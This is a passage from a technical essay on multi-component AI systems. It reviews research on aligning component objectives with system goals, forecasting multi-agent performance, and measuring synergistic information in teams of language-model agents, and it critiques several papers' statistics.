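Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, tested this on a packing problem. Twenty agents each chose a bin for one item, and the aim was to use as few bins as possible without overfilling any. After 200 steps, agents in a team game used 7.84 bins on average. Simulated annealing, a standard search method without learning agents, used 6.00. Agents with a different reward, which was also factored, used 3.32. (All the methods worked with a smoothed version of the bin count.)

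The team game failed because every agent's reward depended on what all the others did, which hid the effect of its own move. Learnability measures this problem. In simplified notation, for a reward U and two possible moves a₁ and a₂,

Λ = |E(U; a₁) − E(U; a₂)| / √(average of Var(U; a)).

An agent's learnability is the difference its own move makes to its average reward, as estimated from its training data, divided by a measure of how much the reward varies for other reasons. If a retriever's choice between two outputs changes its average reward by 0.1, and changes elsewhere in the system give that reward a standard deviation of 0.3, its learnability is about 0.33. If the standard deviation were 0.1, learnability would be 1, and the retriever would need about a ninth as many trials to learn which output has the higher average reward.

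Relevance is easier for a retriever to learn than the system's score because it doesn't depend on the reader model, but the most relevant documents may not produce the best answers.

Tumer and Wolpert state that, in general, a collective cannot both be factored and have infinite learnability for all its agents. Infinite learnability requires each component's reward not to depend on the other components' behaviour. But suppose output A leads to better answers with one reader and output B with another. A reward that ignores the reader must rank A and B the same way in both cases, so in one of them it disagrees with the system's objective.

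### Difference utilities

A difference utility is a compromise that keeps full agreement and reduces the noise. It has the form

g(z) = G(z) − D(the other agents' moves).

Subtracting D doesn't change how the agent's possible moves rank, because D doesn't depend on which move the agent makes. In one version, the "wonderful life utility", D is the system's score with this agent's move replaced by a fixed default.

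The retriever's default could be to return no passages. If the reader's answer without passages has a quality of 0.2, the difference utility is 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.1 for C. The difference utility now orders all three pairs the same way answer quality does, and a retriever trained on it would learn to return B.

The system's score alone would also rank B first, but subtracting the default helps when other components change during training. Suppose the reader is learning too. In an early round, its answer quality is 0.1 without passages and 0.5 with output B. In a later round, it is 0.6 without passages and 0.65 with output C. A retriever rewarded with the system's score would receive more for C than for B. With the difference utility, it receives 0.4 for B and 0.05 for C.

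Any fixed default makes a component's objective agree fully with the system's, but the choice of default affects how easily the component can learn. Wolpert and colleagues also simulated 100 people choosing music formats. They compared a default in which a person chose every format with one in which the person chose none, as in a standard mechanism from economics. Both rewards were factored, but they report that the first did better by more than two orders of magnitude.

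The "aristocrat utility" replaces the default with the average system score over the agent's possible moves, which is 0.57 for the three retriever outputs if they are equally likely. Under mild approximations, it has the highest learnability of any difference utility. Tumer and Wolpert tested it on a problem in which each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a group, and the goal is to minimize the group's average error. Over 1,000 runs with 100 devices, agents with the aristocrat utility did best, followed by a simple search that kept any improvement, and then by agents in a team game, which struggled to learn. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility's advantage over the search grew to a factor of about twenty.

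These agents had only a few moves to choose from, and the system's score was quick to calculate. In a system of language models, calculating each difference utility requires an extra run of everything downstream of the component, so training may take too much compute.

### Learning a reward for each component

*Optimas* (2025) avoids many of these runs by training a model to predict which of a component's outputs will be better for the system. The prediction serves as the component's "local reward", r. For every input x and any two candidate outputs y⁺ and y⁻, it is meant to satisfy an alignment condition:

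r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻) implies E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻].

R is the system's reward, and E is the expectation over the random behaviour of the downstream components. Apart from ties, the condition holds only if factoredness is 1.

To collect training data, the method runs the system as far as the component and samples two outputs. It runs the rest of the system from each and labels the output with the higher average system reward y⁺. A language model with a separate output layer for each component then learns to minimise the average of

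−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

This loss is small when the better output gets a clearly higher local reward. The method can then improve each component with a technique suited to that component, such as reinforcement learning for a model's weights or a comparison of candidates for a prompt.

Each improvement can make the local rewards outdated. If the reader changes, the same passages may lead to different answers, and later components receive unfamiliar inputs. The method therefore collects a few new pairs and updates the local rewards after every accepted change. It accepts a change only if the system's score rises on a small validation set (20 examples in the experiments).

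The researchers tested five systems. In the table, "best rival" is the highest score among the other optimisation methods they tried. The last column gives the share of validation pairs that the local rewards ranked in the same order as the system's reward.

| Task | Components | Before | Best rival | *Optimas* | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 3 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 85% |
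| Medical questions | 4 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 65% |
| Biomedical search | 3 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 77% |
| Multi-step factual questions | 5 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 72% |
| Writing code | 3 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 91% |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 11.9% over the best alternative. For two tasks, however, it doesn't use the highest competing score in its own table, if the unoptimised system is included among the alternatives. Using the highest scores reduces the average gain to 10.6%. Four of the five test sets had 100 examples or fewer. The improvement in product recommendation amounts to about three more correct predictions out of 99, and the improvement in code to fewer than two more tasks out of 70.

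The last column is in effect an estimate of factoredness, and it averages 78%. That is well short of the alignment condition but much better than GPT-4o, which agreed with the system's reward on 49.5% of pairs, about chance, when the researchers asked it to score the same kinds of output after seeing 20 examples. How good a component's output looks may therefore be a poor guide to whether it helps the system.

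Among the five systems, those with higher agreement did not improve more. The code-writing system had the highest agreement but improved least on its starting score, perhaps because its components had less room to improve. Comparisons within a system are more informative. In both the recommendation system and the system for factual questions, the researchers optimised one component with local rewards of varying quality, and higher agreement generally led to a better system.

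They also varied the number of passages a retriever returned, across seven settings between 1 and 25. By my count from the published scores, the component's and the system's objectives agreed on 17 of the 21 pairs of settings, a factoredness of 0.81.

The local reward was highest with 5 passages and the system's score was highest with 10, but choosing 5 would have lowered F1 by less than half a point.

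Even perfect agreement on order would not guarantee that the system improves. *Optimas* assumes in its proof that if a change raises the average local reward, it raises the reward on almost every input. Suppose a change raises the local reward by 1.0 on one question and lowers it by 0.5 on another, while answer quality rises by 0.1 on the first and falls by 0.3 on the second. Local reward and quality move in the same direction on each question, but the average local reward rises while average quality falls. This can't happen if the local reward also matches the sizes of the differences in quality, but the training pairs record only which output was better. The validation check is therefore an important safeguard, though it is noisy because it uses 20 examples.

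The method also changes one component at a time, so at best it reaches a point where no change to a single component would help. It can miss an improvement that requires changing two together.

A component can agree with the system's objective even when that objective doesn't match what the operator wants. In the system for factual questions, the local reward came to favour short answers, which the researchers attribute to the use of F1 as the system's score. An operator who wanted full explanations would have got the wrong kind of answer, even though the component was well aligned with the system's objective.

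### One objective for two components

An earlier remedy, *Mismatched No More* (2021), gives two components the same objective. It addresses the objective mismatch in reinforcement learning between a dynamics model and a policy, the component that chooses the actions. Both maximise the right-hand side of

log E_real[Σ γᵗ r] ≥ E_model[Σ γᵗ r̃], where

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ).

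The left-hand side is the logarithm of the policy's total reward in the real environment, with later rewards discounted by γ. The right-hand side uses situations generated by the model. The real probability of the next state is p and the model's is q, so the policy loses reward for relying on events that the model makes too likely. Because p is unknown, a third network learns to distinguish real transitions from generated ones, and its output is used to estimate p/q.

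The inequality holds for any model and any policy with positive rewards. If the right-hand side is high, the real reward must be high too. But the right-hand side is only a lower bound, so a change can raise it while the real reward falls. The two components agree fully with each other, but not necessarily with the system's objective. The guarantee also requires the third network to be optimal.

The best model under this objective need not be the most accurate. In a simulated grid where random disturbances pushed the agent in all directions equally, the trained model predicted that these disturbances would tend to push it towards the goal. The agent still learned faster than one trained with a perfect model, perhaps because the optimistic predictions helped it find the goal.

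On simulated robots, including the p/q term in the policy's reward worsened performance because it discouraged exploration. The researchers removed the term from the policy's reward but kept the new objective for the model. This version roughly matched a leading method on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. These results support the new way of training the model, but they don't test a shared objective because the policy and the model now had different objectives.

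### What several copies of a model can produce together

A designer can also give several copies of one model different objectives and combine their outputs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) analyses when this produces results that no single copy could.

In this theory, an output is a list of amounts, such as how much of a reading list covers each topic. The designer gives each copy of the model a reward and a budget, and the copy produces the output with the highest reward that the budget allows. The model may be unable to produce some combinations of amounts, and the reward can depend only on broad features of the output because prompts are imprecise. Combining outputs helps if the designer can get each output from a single copy but can't get the combined result from one.

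Suppose a designer wants a reading list split evenly between complexity theory and macroeconomics, but can reward only "computer science" and "economics". A third topic, mechanism design, counts 0.6 towards each. With a budget of 1, the desired list scores 0.5 on both features, while a list of only mechanism design scores 0.6 on both, so no reward that increases with these features will produce the desired list. But a copy rewarded only for computer science lists only complexity theory, one rewarded only for economics lists only macroeconomics, and averaging their outputs gives the even split.

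Neither reward describes what the designer wants. But with the economics list held fixed, the other copy contributes most by writing a list about complexity theory alone, which its reward also favours. A check of factoredness therefore has to hold the rest of the system fixed.

The gain in this example comes from combining topics that no single list contains, which the paper calls support expansion. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan identify two other sources of gain:

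- **Feasibility expansion** gets around a limit on what the model can produce. Suppose every useful list also contains some errors, but two copies make different errors. Keeping only the items that both lists share removes the errors.
- **Binding-set contraction** gets around a limit on what rewards can bring about. Suppose the desired topic adds little to the reward, so each copy includes only as much of it as the model's limits force it to, alongside other material. If the other material differs between copies, keeping the shared items leaves only the desired topic.

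Combining outputs provably adds nothing, however coarse the features, unless it works through at least one of three mechanisms. One of these, feasibility expansion, always produces a gain for some set of features. The other two must meet a stricter condition to do so. For example, three outputs that each lack a different one of three topics can be combined into a list with all three, but this never gives the designer anything that a single copy couldn't.

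Keeping only shared items therefore never helps if the model has no limits on what it can produce. Adding outputs together can still help if the designer's rewards are coarse enough. Picking one copy's output unchanged adds nothing, because the designer could have obtained it from that copy alone.

In a test with GPT-4o-mini, merging one copy's list about computer science theory with another copy's list about economics gave a list that was 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics. The closest result from any single prompt that named those two broad topics was 74% complexity theory and no macroeconomics. But a single copy covered both about equally when the prompt named complexity theory and macroeconomics, so making the prompt more precise worked as well as adding a second copy.

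The theory assumes that a copy always gives the same output for the same reward, and that its reward depends only on its own output. It therefore doesn't cover the benefit of sampling many varied answers and choosing the best, or of letting copies respond to one another over several rounds.

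## Forecasting the system's results from measurements of its components

If a component's objective agrees with the system's, a developer knows which changes to the component will help, but not how well the finished system will perform. Someone deciding whether to build the system needs a numerical estimate of its performance before the first run.

### Independent errors

The simplest forecast multiplies the components' success rates. Suppose a system works in five steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the final result is correct only if all five succeed. If the steps fail independently of one another, the forecast is

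0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

The system then fails 23% of the time, about four and a half times as often as a single step.

If the steps tend to fail on the same tasks, the system does better than a forecast that assumes independent failures. At one extreme, every step fails on the same 5% of tasks and the system succeeds on the other 95%. At the other, no two steps fail on the same task, so the failures add up to 25% and the system succeeds on 75%. The forecast that assumes independence is therefore close to the worst case for a chain without checks.

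Shared errors make a system less reliable when its components are supposed to back one another up. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong 0.7% of the time. If they all err on the same questions, the vote is wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Adding a checker can raise or lower a system's success rate. If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, the system succeeds about 77% of the time. If a checker catches half of each step's errors and the system repairs them, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the system succeeds 88% of the time. But if the checker also makes 3% of the correct results wrong, the system succeeds only 76% of the time, slightly less than without a checker.

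Later steps may also repair earlier mistakes. Suppose each step preserves 95% of the correct results it receives and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. After five steps, the system succeeds 87% of the time, whereas multiplying the 95% rates together predicts 77%. The difference grows with the number of steps. After 20 steps, the product has fallen to 36%, while the success rate with recovery has levelled off at about 86%.

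So the same step score can lead to very different system scores. To predict the system score, a forecaster also needs to know how much the steps' errors overlap and how often the system repairs them, and tests of single components don't measure either. The forecast also depends on each step still scoring 95% on the inputs it receives inside the system.

### An equation fitted to 260 agent systems

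Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured many systems and fitted one equation to the results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents work separately and software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator (a coordinating agent) assigns work to three others and reviews what they return.
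- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its other agents can also exchange some messages directly.

The researchers ran all five architectures with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, which cover web research, financial analysis, crafting items in Minecraft and office tasks. The latest version of the paper adds two benchmarks, on software repair and command-line work, using eight of the models. All 260 configurations (4 × 45 + 2 × 40) had the same tools and similar computing budgets.

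No architecture was best on every task. Centralised teams raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% in financial analysis, but lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2% in Minecraft. In finance, the agents could usefully study news, company filings and operations separately. In Minecraft, crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams spent much of their budget dividing up work that one agent could do directly.

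The equation forecasts a configuration's success rate from a constant and 19 terms. Five of the terms are the model's score on a general intelligence index, its square, the number of tools, the number of agents, and a single agent's success rate on the task. Another five describe coordination: the extra computation, the number of messages per turn, the overlap between the agents' work, efficiency (success divided by the relative number of turns) and error amplification. The remaining nine are products, such as efficiency times the number of tools, included to test whether one factor changes the effect of another.

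The paper derives from this equation a practical rule that using a team of agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of tasks. The evidence for this rule is weaker than the paper suggests. The rule depends on the term for the product of single-agent success and team size, which is no longer significant after adjusting for configurations that share a benchmark (p = 0.105). The paper cites the separate term for single-agent success, which remains significant (p = 0.004). But that term is positive, so it only shows that systems tend to do better on tasks that single agents also do well.

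### What the fit means for one new system

The equation explains 46.3% of the variance in the success rates the researchers fitted it to. They also tested it with five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting it to four fifths of the configurations and forecasting the success rates of the rest. In these forecasts, it explained 37.3% of the variance, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points between folds.

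A forecast that explains 0.373 of the variance has a typical error √(1 − 0.373) ≈ 0.79 times that of always guessing the average. The paper's other fit statistics imply that success rates had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, so the equation reduces the typical error from about 19 points to 15. If the equation forecasts 50% for a new system, any result between about 20% and 80% would be unsurprising. Part of this uncertainty is noise in the results, since the two added benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration.

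The model's index score, the number of tools and the number of agents account for most of the equation's accuracy. A version with only these three inputs explains 0.360 of the variance in cross-validation. The full equation's sixteen extra parameters reduce the typical error by only about 0.2 points. The paper also compares four versions by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better, and the full equation has the highest, although the paper presents it as the best.

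Replacing the general index with a more relevant score, each model's average single-agent result on the six benchmarks, slightly raised the share of variance explained, to 0.413. However, those single-agent results are also among the outcomes the equation forecasts.

The cross-validation held out individual configurations, so the equation had usually been fitted to results from the same architecture and benchmark with other models. This tests whether the equation can fill gaps in a table of known systems. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates on a benchmark left out of the fitting entirely remains difficult.

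The equation was also tested on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using the web research benchmark. All three had the same index score, so the equation gave each the same five forecasts, one per architecture. The forecasts were off by an average of 7.7 points, or 6.1 points when counting only the teams.

A much simpler forecast is nearly as accurate. It assumes that a model's teams will score the same as the model does as a single agent, and it is off by 7.0 points on average.

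The equation also ranked the hybrid team first for all three models, predicting it would score 56%. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and another team beat them by 6 to 9 points each time. The paper reports that the equation picks the best architecture in 87% of held-out cases, but it picked the wrong one for all three of these models.

### Error amplification

The paper reports two widely repeated error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The first seems to mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many errors as a single agent, which simple probability does not allow.

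Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, works out the limit. Let n agents each do a separate part of a task, let each make an error with probability p, and let the result fail if any error survives. The amplification A is the team's failure rate divided by p. If errors are independent,

A = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p ≤ n.

If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d). In Banu's example, three agents write parts of a software change, each with a 10% error rate. Without a reviewer, the change fails 27.1% of the time, an amplification of 2.71. A reviewer who catches half the errors reduces the failure rate to 14.3% and the amplification to 1.43.

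The limit of n holds even if the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the agents' separate chances of error. A team can exceed the limit only if its agents err with probability greater than p when they work in the team, for example because they pass mistakes to one another. The independent teams had three agents that exchanged no messages, so this model limits them to 3, far below 17.2.

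This is because the latest version of the paper defines 17.2 and 4.4 as "trace-level" factors, which are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's records. The paper defines a separate "task-level" factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The table compares the two, with the task-level ratio calculated from the paper's average success rates.

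| Architecture | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The failure rates are well within the limit of n. They could not have produced a factor of 17.2, because a single agent failed at 53.4% of tasks and a team that failed at every task would have a ratio of only 1.87.

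Trace-level amplification does not predict which team does best. Decentralised teams had a higher amplification factor than centralised ones but succeeded slightly more often. In the regression, the coefficient on amplification is statistically indistinguishable from zero (0.014, 95% interval −0.047 to 0.074), and so is the coefficient on its interaction with the number of tools. But its interaction with single-agent success is significant.

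This is weak evidence about whether errors spread. The paper gives each architecture one fixed value for each coordination measure, including amplification, and five architectures are too few to separate the effects of amplification, overhead, messages, overlap, efficiency and team size.

An earlier version of the paper, which covered 180 configurations, also reported 17.2 and 4.4 and described them as the factors by which teams amplify errors. Other figures changed considerably when the researchers added two benchmarks and revised the analysis.

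| Result | 180 configurations | 260 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in cross-validation | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Single-agent success × team size | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | −0.330 | −0.096 |

The earlier version also claimed that the equation explained 89% of the variance when the researchers held out a whole domain. The latest version omits this claim.

### Following an error through a team

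The regression treats each team as a unit. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead measure how each agent responds to an error and combine these responses into a forecast for the team. They tested this method, called REPA, with three Qwen language models in six workflows, including a sequence of agents, a debate and a vote. The questions came from HotpotQA and require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages.

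The researchers run each question twice, once normally and once with an error in the text that the agents receive. A language model writes the error as a small edit, such as a changed date or name. The altered text goes either to every agent that receives the shared input or to just one agent.

Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs. For each agent, it scores how much the input and the output each changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance.

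From these scores, the researchers estimate two sets of numbers for each agent. The first, A, describes how the inserted error and changes in upstream agents' messages alter the agent's input. The second, M, describes how a change in its input alters its output:

change in input = A × (inserted error and upstream changes)

change in output = M × change in input.

The forecast starts with a measurement of the inserted error where it enters the team, then applies these equations to each agent in turn. Each agent's predicted output change is the input to the next agent's equation, so the forecast doesn't use the later agents' actual messages.

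In a constructed example with one type of error, an edit changes the first agent's input by 0.8. This agent passes on half of any change, so its output changes by 0.4. The second agent also sees other material, so its input changes by 90% of the first agent's output change, or 0.36. If it passes on 70% of that, the forecast change in the final answer is about 0.25. In a workflow with several routes, the method adds the contributions from each.

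Yu and colleagues compared REPA with three forecasts that leave out the agents in between. One multiplies the inserted error by a single number. Another uses a separate number for each of the four types of change. A third, the direct matrix, also lets a change of one type lead to a change of another. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Forecast | Rank correlation with measured responses | Mean absolute error |
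|---|---|---|
| Single number | 0.04 to 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| One number per type | 0.09 to 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.28 |
| Direct matrix | 0.36 to 0.58 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| REPA | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

REPA ranks the experimental conditions far better than the others, with an average correlation of 0.84. But its average error is still 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for the single number.

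The comparison favours REPA in one respect, because its equations distinguish an error given to every agent from one given to a single agent, while the three rival methods pool the two cases. Averaged over the six workflows, a factual error in the shared input lowered the accuracy of final answers by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4. A fairer comparison would include a method that uses one average response for each workflow and each placement of the error. Without it, we can't tell how much of REPA's advantage comes from following the error through the agents.

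Bias in the scoring could also have made these forecasts match the results more closely. The same observer scored both the measurements used to make the forecasts and the results used to judge them. It was told which error the researchers had inserted, but was instructed not to treat this as evidence.

### Why the ranking can be good and the size wrong

As in the comparison of retrievers, a rank correlation stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. It can also hide small errors that multiply along a chain. If the equations overstate by 10% what each of five agents passes on, the final forecast is 61% too high, but the ranking of conditions that pass through the same agents doesn't change.

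REPA's rank correlation compares whole conditions, each averaged over many questions, while its absolute error measures how far forecasts are from the results of individual runs. Suppose an agent copies a false date in 60% of runs and rejects it in the rest, so the change in each run is either 1 or 0. A forecast of 0.6 matches the average, but it is off by 0.4 when the agent copies the date and by 0.6 when it doesn't, which gives an average error of 0.48.

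Predictions can also be accurate in rank but not in size, depending on the subject. Yu and colleagues tested REPA on ten sets of questions. For DNA, the rank correlation was 0.93 and the average error was 0.02. For photosynthesis, the correlation was still 0.82, but the average error was 0.39.

REPA's ranking can help a developer decide where to add a check, but it forecasts how much an answer changes, not how likely the answer is to be wrong.

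REPA also cannot yet forecast the behaviour of a system that nobody has built. It estimates each agent's responses inside a particular workflow, then tests the forecast on new questions in that same workflow, so its measurements come from the system being forecast. A stronger test would measure agents in one workflow and forecast their behaviour in another.

### Making an honest forecast

1. Fix the forecast before the run. This includes the formula and every number that goes into it, and each number must be available before the system exists. The efficiency term in the agent regression fails this test if it comes from the new system, because its formula contains the system's success rate. A forecaster can use the value from earlier systems of the same kind, but should say so.

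2. Hold out whole architectures. With the 260 configurations, this would mean fitting the equation to four architectures, forecasting all 52 configurations of the fifth, and repeating the process for each architecture. Holding out single configurations answers an easier question. If the new system will do a new kind of task, the forecaster should hold out whole benchmarks as well.

3. Compare the forecast with a trivial baseline. Suitable baselines include the average of past systems, the score of a single agent, and the product of the steps' success rates. The forecaster should choose these before the run too, and report the strongest.

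4. Report the size of the miss as well as the ranking, next to the variation between repeated runs. If the forecast is meant to help choose an architecture, also report the performance lost by following its recommendation.

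## Testing for information that only the whole system carries

A team can do something that none of its members does alone, and a forecast of its score won't reveal this. One possible sign is that the state of the whole team helps predict what happens next, even though no member's state does so on its own. Researchers who study flocks and brains developed tests for this kind of information, and these tests also work on teams of language models.

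### Mutual information, redundancy and synergy

Mutual information measures how much the uncertainty about one quantity falls, on average, once another is known. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. In symbols, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. The mutual information is 1 bit if X is an exact record of a fair coin toss Y, and 0 if X is an unrelated toss.

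The information that two components provide about an outcome can be redundant, unique or synergistic. Redundant information is available from either component, as when two thermometers in one room give much the same information about its temperature. Unique information is available from only one of them. Synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, a staircase light often has two switches and is on only when both are up or both are down. The position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it.

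For two components X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, these quantities add up as follows:

I(X₁; Y) = redundancy + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy.

A tester can estimate the left-hand sides from data, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Calculating synergy therefore requires a further definition, usually of redundancy, and researchers have proposed many.

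### A test that avoids the choice of definition

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, proposed a test that works without settling on one of them. The tester chooses a summary signal V, calculated from the state of all the parts, such as the centre of a flock of birds. The test compares how well V predicts its own next value with how well the parts predict it separately:

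Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part k now; V next).

Suppose a system consists of two bits that change at random, except that their parity (whether they are equal or different) stays the same. The current parity then provides 1 bit of information about the next parity. Neither bit alone provides any, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or not. So Ψ = 1 − (0 + 0) = +1.

Now suppose the two bits are always identical and never change, and V is their common value. V provides 1 bit of information about its next value, but so does each part. The sum counts the same information twice, so Ψ = 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

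Rosas and colleagues prove that a positive value implies synergy under any definition that has a few basic properties. A negative value is inconclusive, because redundancy can hide synergy. Suppose each of three agents holds a copy of one unchanging bit and also a private bit, and the parity of the three private bits persists. If V consists of the shared bit and the parity, it provides 2 bits about its next value. Each agent alone provides 1 bit, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1. The identical bits have the same value, but this system has one bit of synergy.

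A positive value also means less than it may seem to. Suppose two tossed coins lie untouched on a table, and V is the number of heads. V provides 1.5 bits about its next value and each coin provides 0.5, so Ψ is +0.5. The coins don't interact at all, and anyone who looks at both can predict the count perfectly. Synergy therefore doesn't imply coordination, nor does it imply decoupling, since a forecast based on both parts together would be right. It shows only that measurements of one part at a time leave something out. (Rosas and colleagues call the case of persistent parity "causal decoupling", which is a different idea from a departure from a forecast.)

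### Ten agents guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied such tests to a game that other researchers had designed for human players. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, all the agents receive the same feedback, "too high" or "too low". They cannot communicate and don't know each other's guesses or the size of the group.

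Agents that all follow the same strategy usually fail. If the target is 143 and all ten agents guess 14, their total of 140 is too low. If they all then guess 15, their total of 150 is too high, and the group may alternate between the two forever. The group could succeed if three agents guessed 15 and seven guessed 14, but they have to arrive at this division without discussing it.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

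- **Plain** gave the rules and advised each agent to guess the midpoint of the range that remained.
- **Persona** added a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **ToM**, short for "theory of mind", included a persona and also asked the agent to consider what others might guess and to complement them.

The pairwise test measures the information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide only when taken together. Riedl calculated this for all 45 pairs in a group and took the median. The whole-system test is Ψ, with the group's error (its total minus the target) as the summary signal. Another test measures how much information three agents' guesses provide about the group's next error, and checks whether this is more than the most informative two of them provide.

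In short runs, chance alone makes unrelated numbers look related, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One control swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles. Another cut each run into two-round blocks and changed their order, keeping the blocks aligned across all agents, according to the paper's appendix. This removes longer patterns in time but doesn't isolate coordination, because even agents that ignored one another would look different from their shuffled version if their guesses changed slowly. Riedl also compared the groups with simulated agents that each searched for the midpoint and ignored the others, which isolates coordination better.

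### What the tests found

In the whole-system test, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but the combined p-value for all 600 groups was below 10⁻¹⁶. A combined test can detect a slight tendency across many groups, but this result doesn't show that any particular group is synergistic. After Riedl removed linear trends and subtracted the median of the shuffled data, the median Ψ was 0.07, and Ψ was below zero in at least a quarter of the groups. The evidence was strongest for the Plain prompt and weakest for the ToM prompt (p = 0.02), which included a request to coordinate.

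Some of this apparent synergy may come from how Riedl prepared the data. He sorted the guesses and the group error each into two categories, roughly high and low. The proof that a positive Ψ implies synergy assumes that the recorded states of the parts determine the summary signal, but ten labels of "high" or "low" don't determine the category of the total. The group error may therefore predict its own future value better than the labels do only because the labels discard detail. Riedl acknowledges that using two categories could inflate synergy. He got similar results when he repeated the test with three, but three categories also discard detail.

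Which prompt appears to produce synergy depends on the control. In the pairwise test, 37% of the Plain groups, 44% of the Persona groups and 18% of the ToM groups had p-values below 0.05. With three categories and the simulated midpoint-searchers as the control, only the ToM groups showed synergy (p = 0.025).

The ToM prompt had a clearer effect on alignment. Under that prompt, three agents' guesses predicted the next group error (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), with no sign of this under the other prompts. But the three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among them, so Riedl attributes the effect to alignment between pairs. Agents in the Persona and ToM groups also differed more consistently from one another, for instance by always guessing higher or lower than the rest.

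### Synergy and success

With GPT-4.1, success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Riedl then examined whether groups with more synergy succeeded more often. Because groups stop playing once they succeed, failing groups have more time to develop patterns. He therefore calculated synergy from the first ten rounds only. About 23% of groups had finished before then, and he adjusted the analysis for their absence.

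Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014 for the interaction), which fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different roles. Riedl also estimated that the ToM prompt improved success by 3.4 percentage points by increasing synergy, but the 95% interval extends down to zero.

He repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. The table gives the success rates and the combined p-value for the whole-system test.

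| Model | Plain | Persona | ToM | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

Gemini had the highest success rates. Its median Ψ was significantly above zero with two of the three prompts, but its combined p-value did not indicate synergy. All four models passed the combined version of the pairwise test, even the small Llama model, whose groups nearly always failed the task. Three of the four succeeded more often with a persona alone than with a persona and an instruction to think about the other agents. Qwen3's agents often reasoned in circles about what the others might be doing, so Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

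The experiments show that prompts can change how a team's guesses depend on one another. They do not test whether the team's success differs from what the agents' individual results would predict, because Riedl made no such prediction. He also did not compare teams with single agents, and he used only one task.

### Should claims of emergence rest on these measures?

Researchers use "emergence" for a team that outperforms its members, for interactions inside a neural network and for people who do better with an AI's help. Without a common criterion, nobody can compare these claims or show that one is false. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that behaviour counts as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

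Riedl and Rosas's best evidence that synergy matters comes from within single models. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured synergy between attention heads, the units a language model uses to relate parts of a text to one another. Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. Riedl and Rosas report that switching off the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than switching off redundant ones. This evidence comes from an intervention, not just a correlation, but the heads were trained together in one network, and separately trained components may behave differently.

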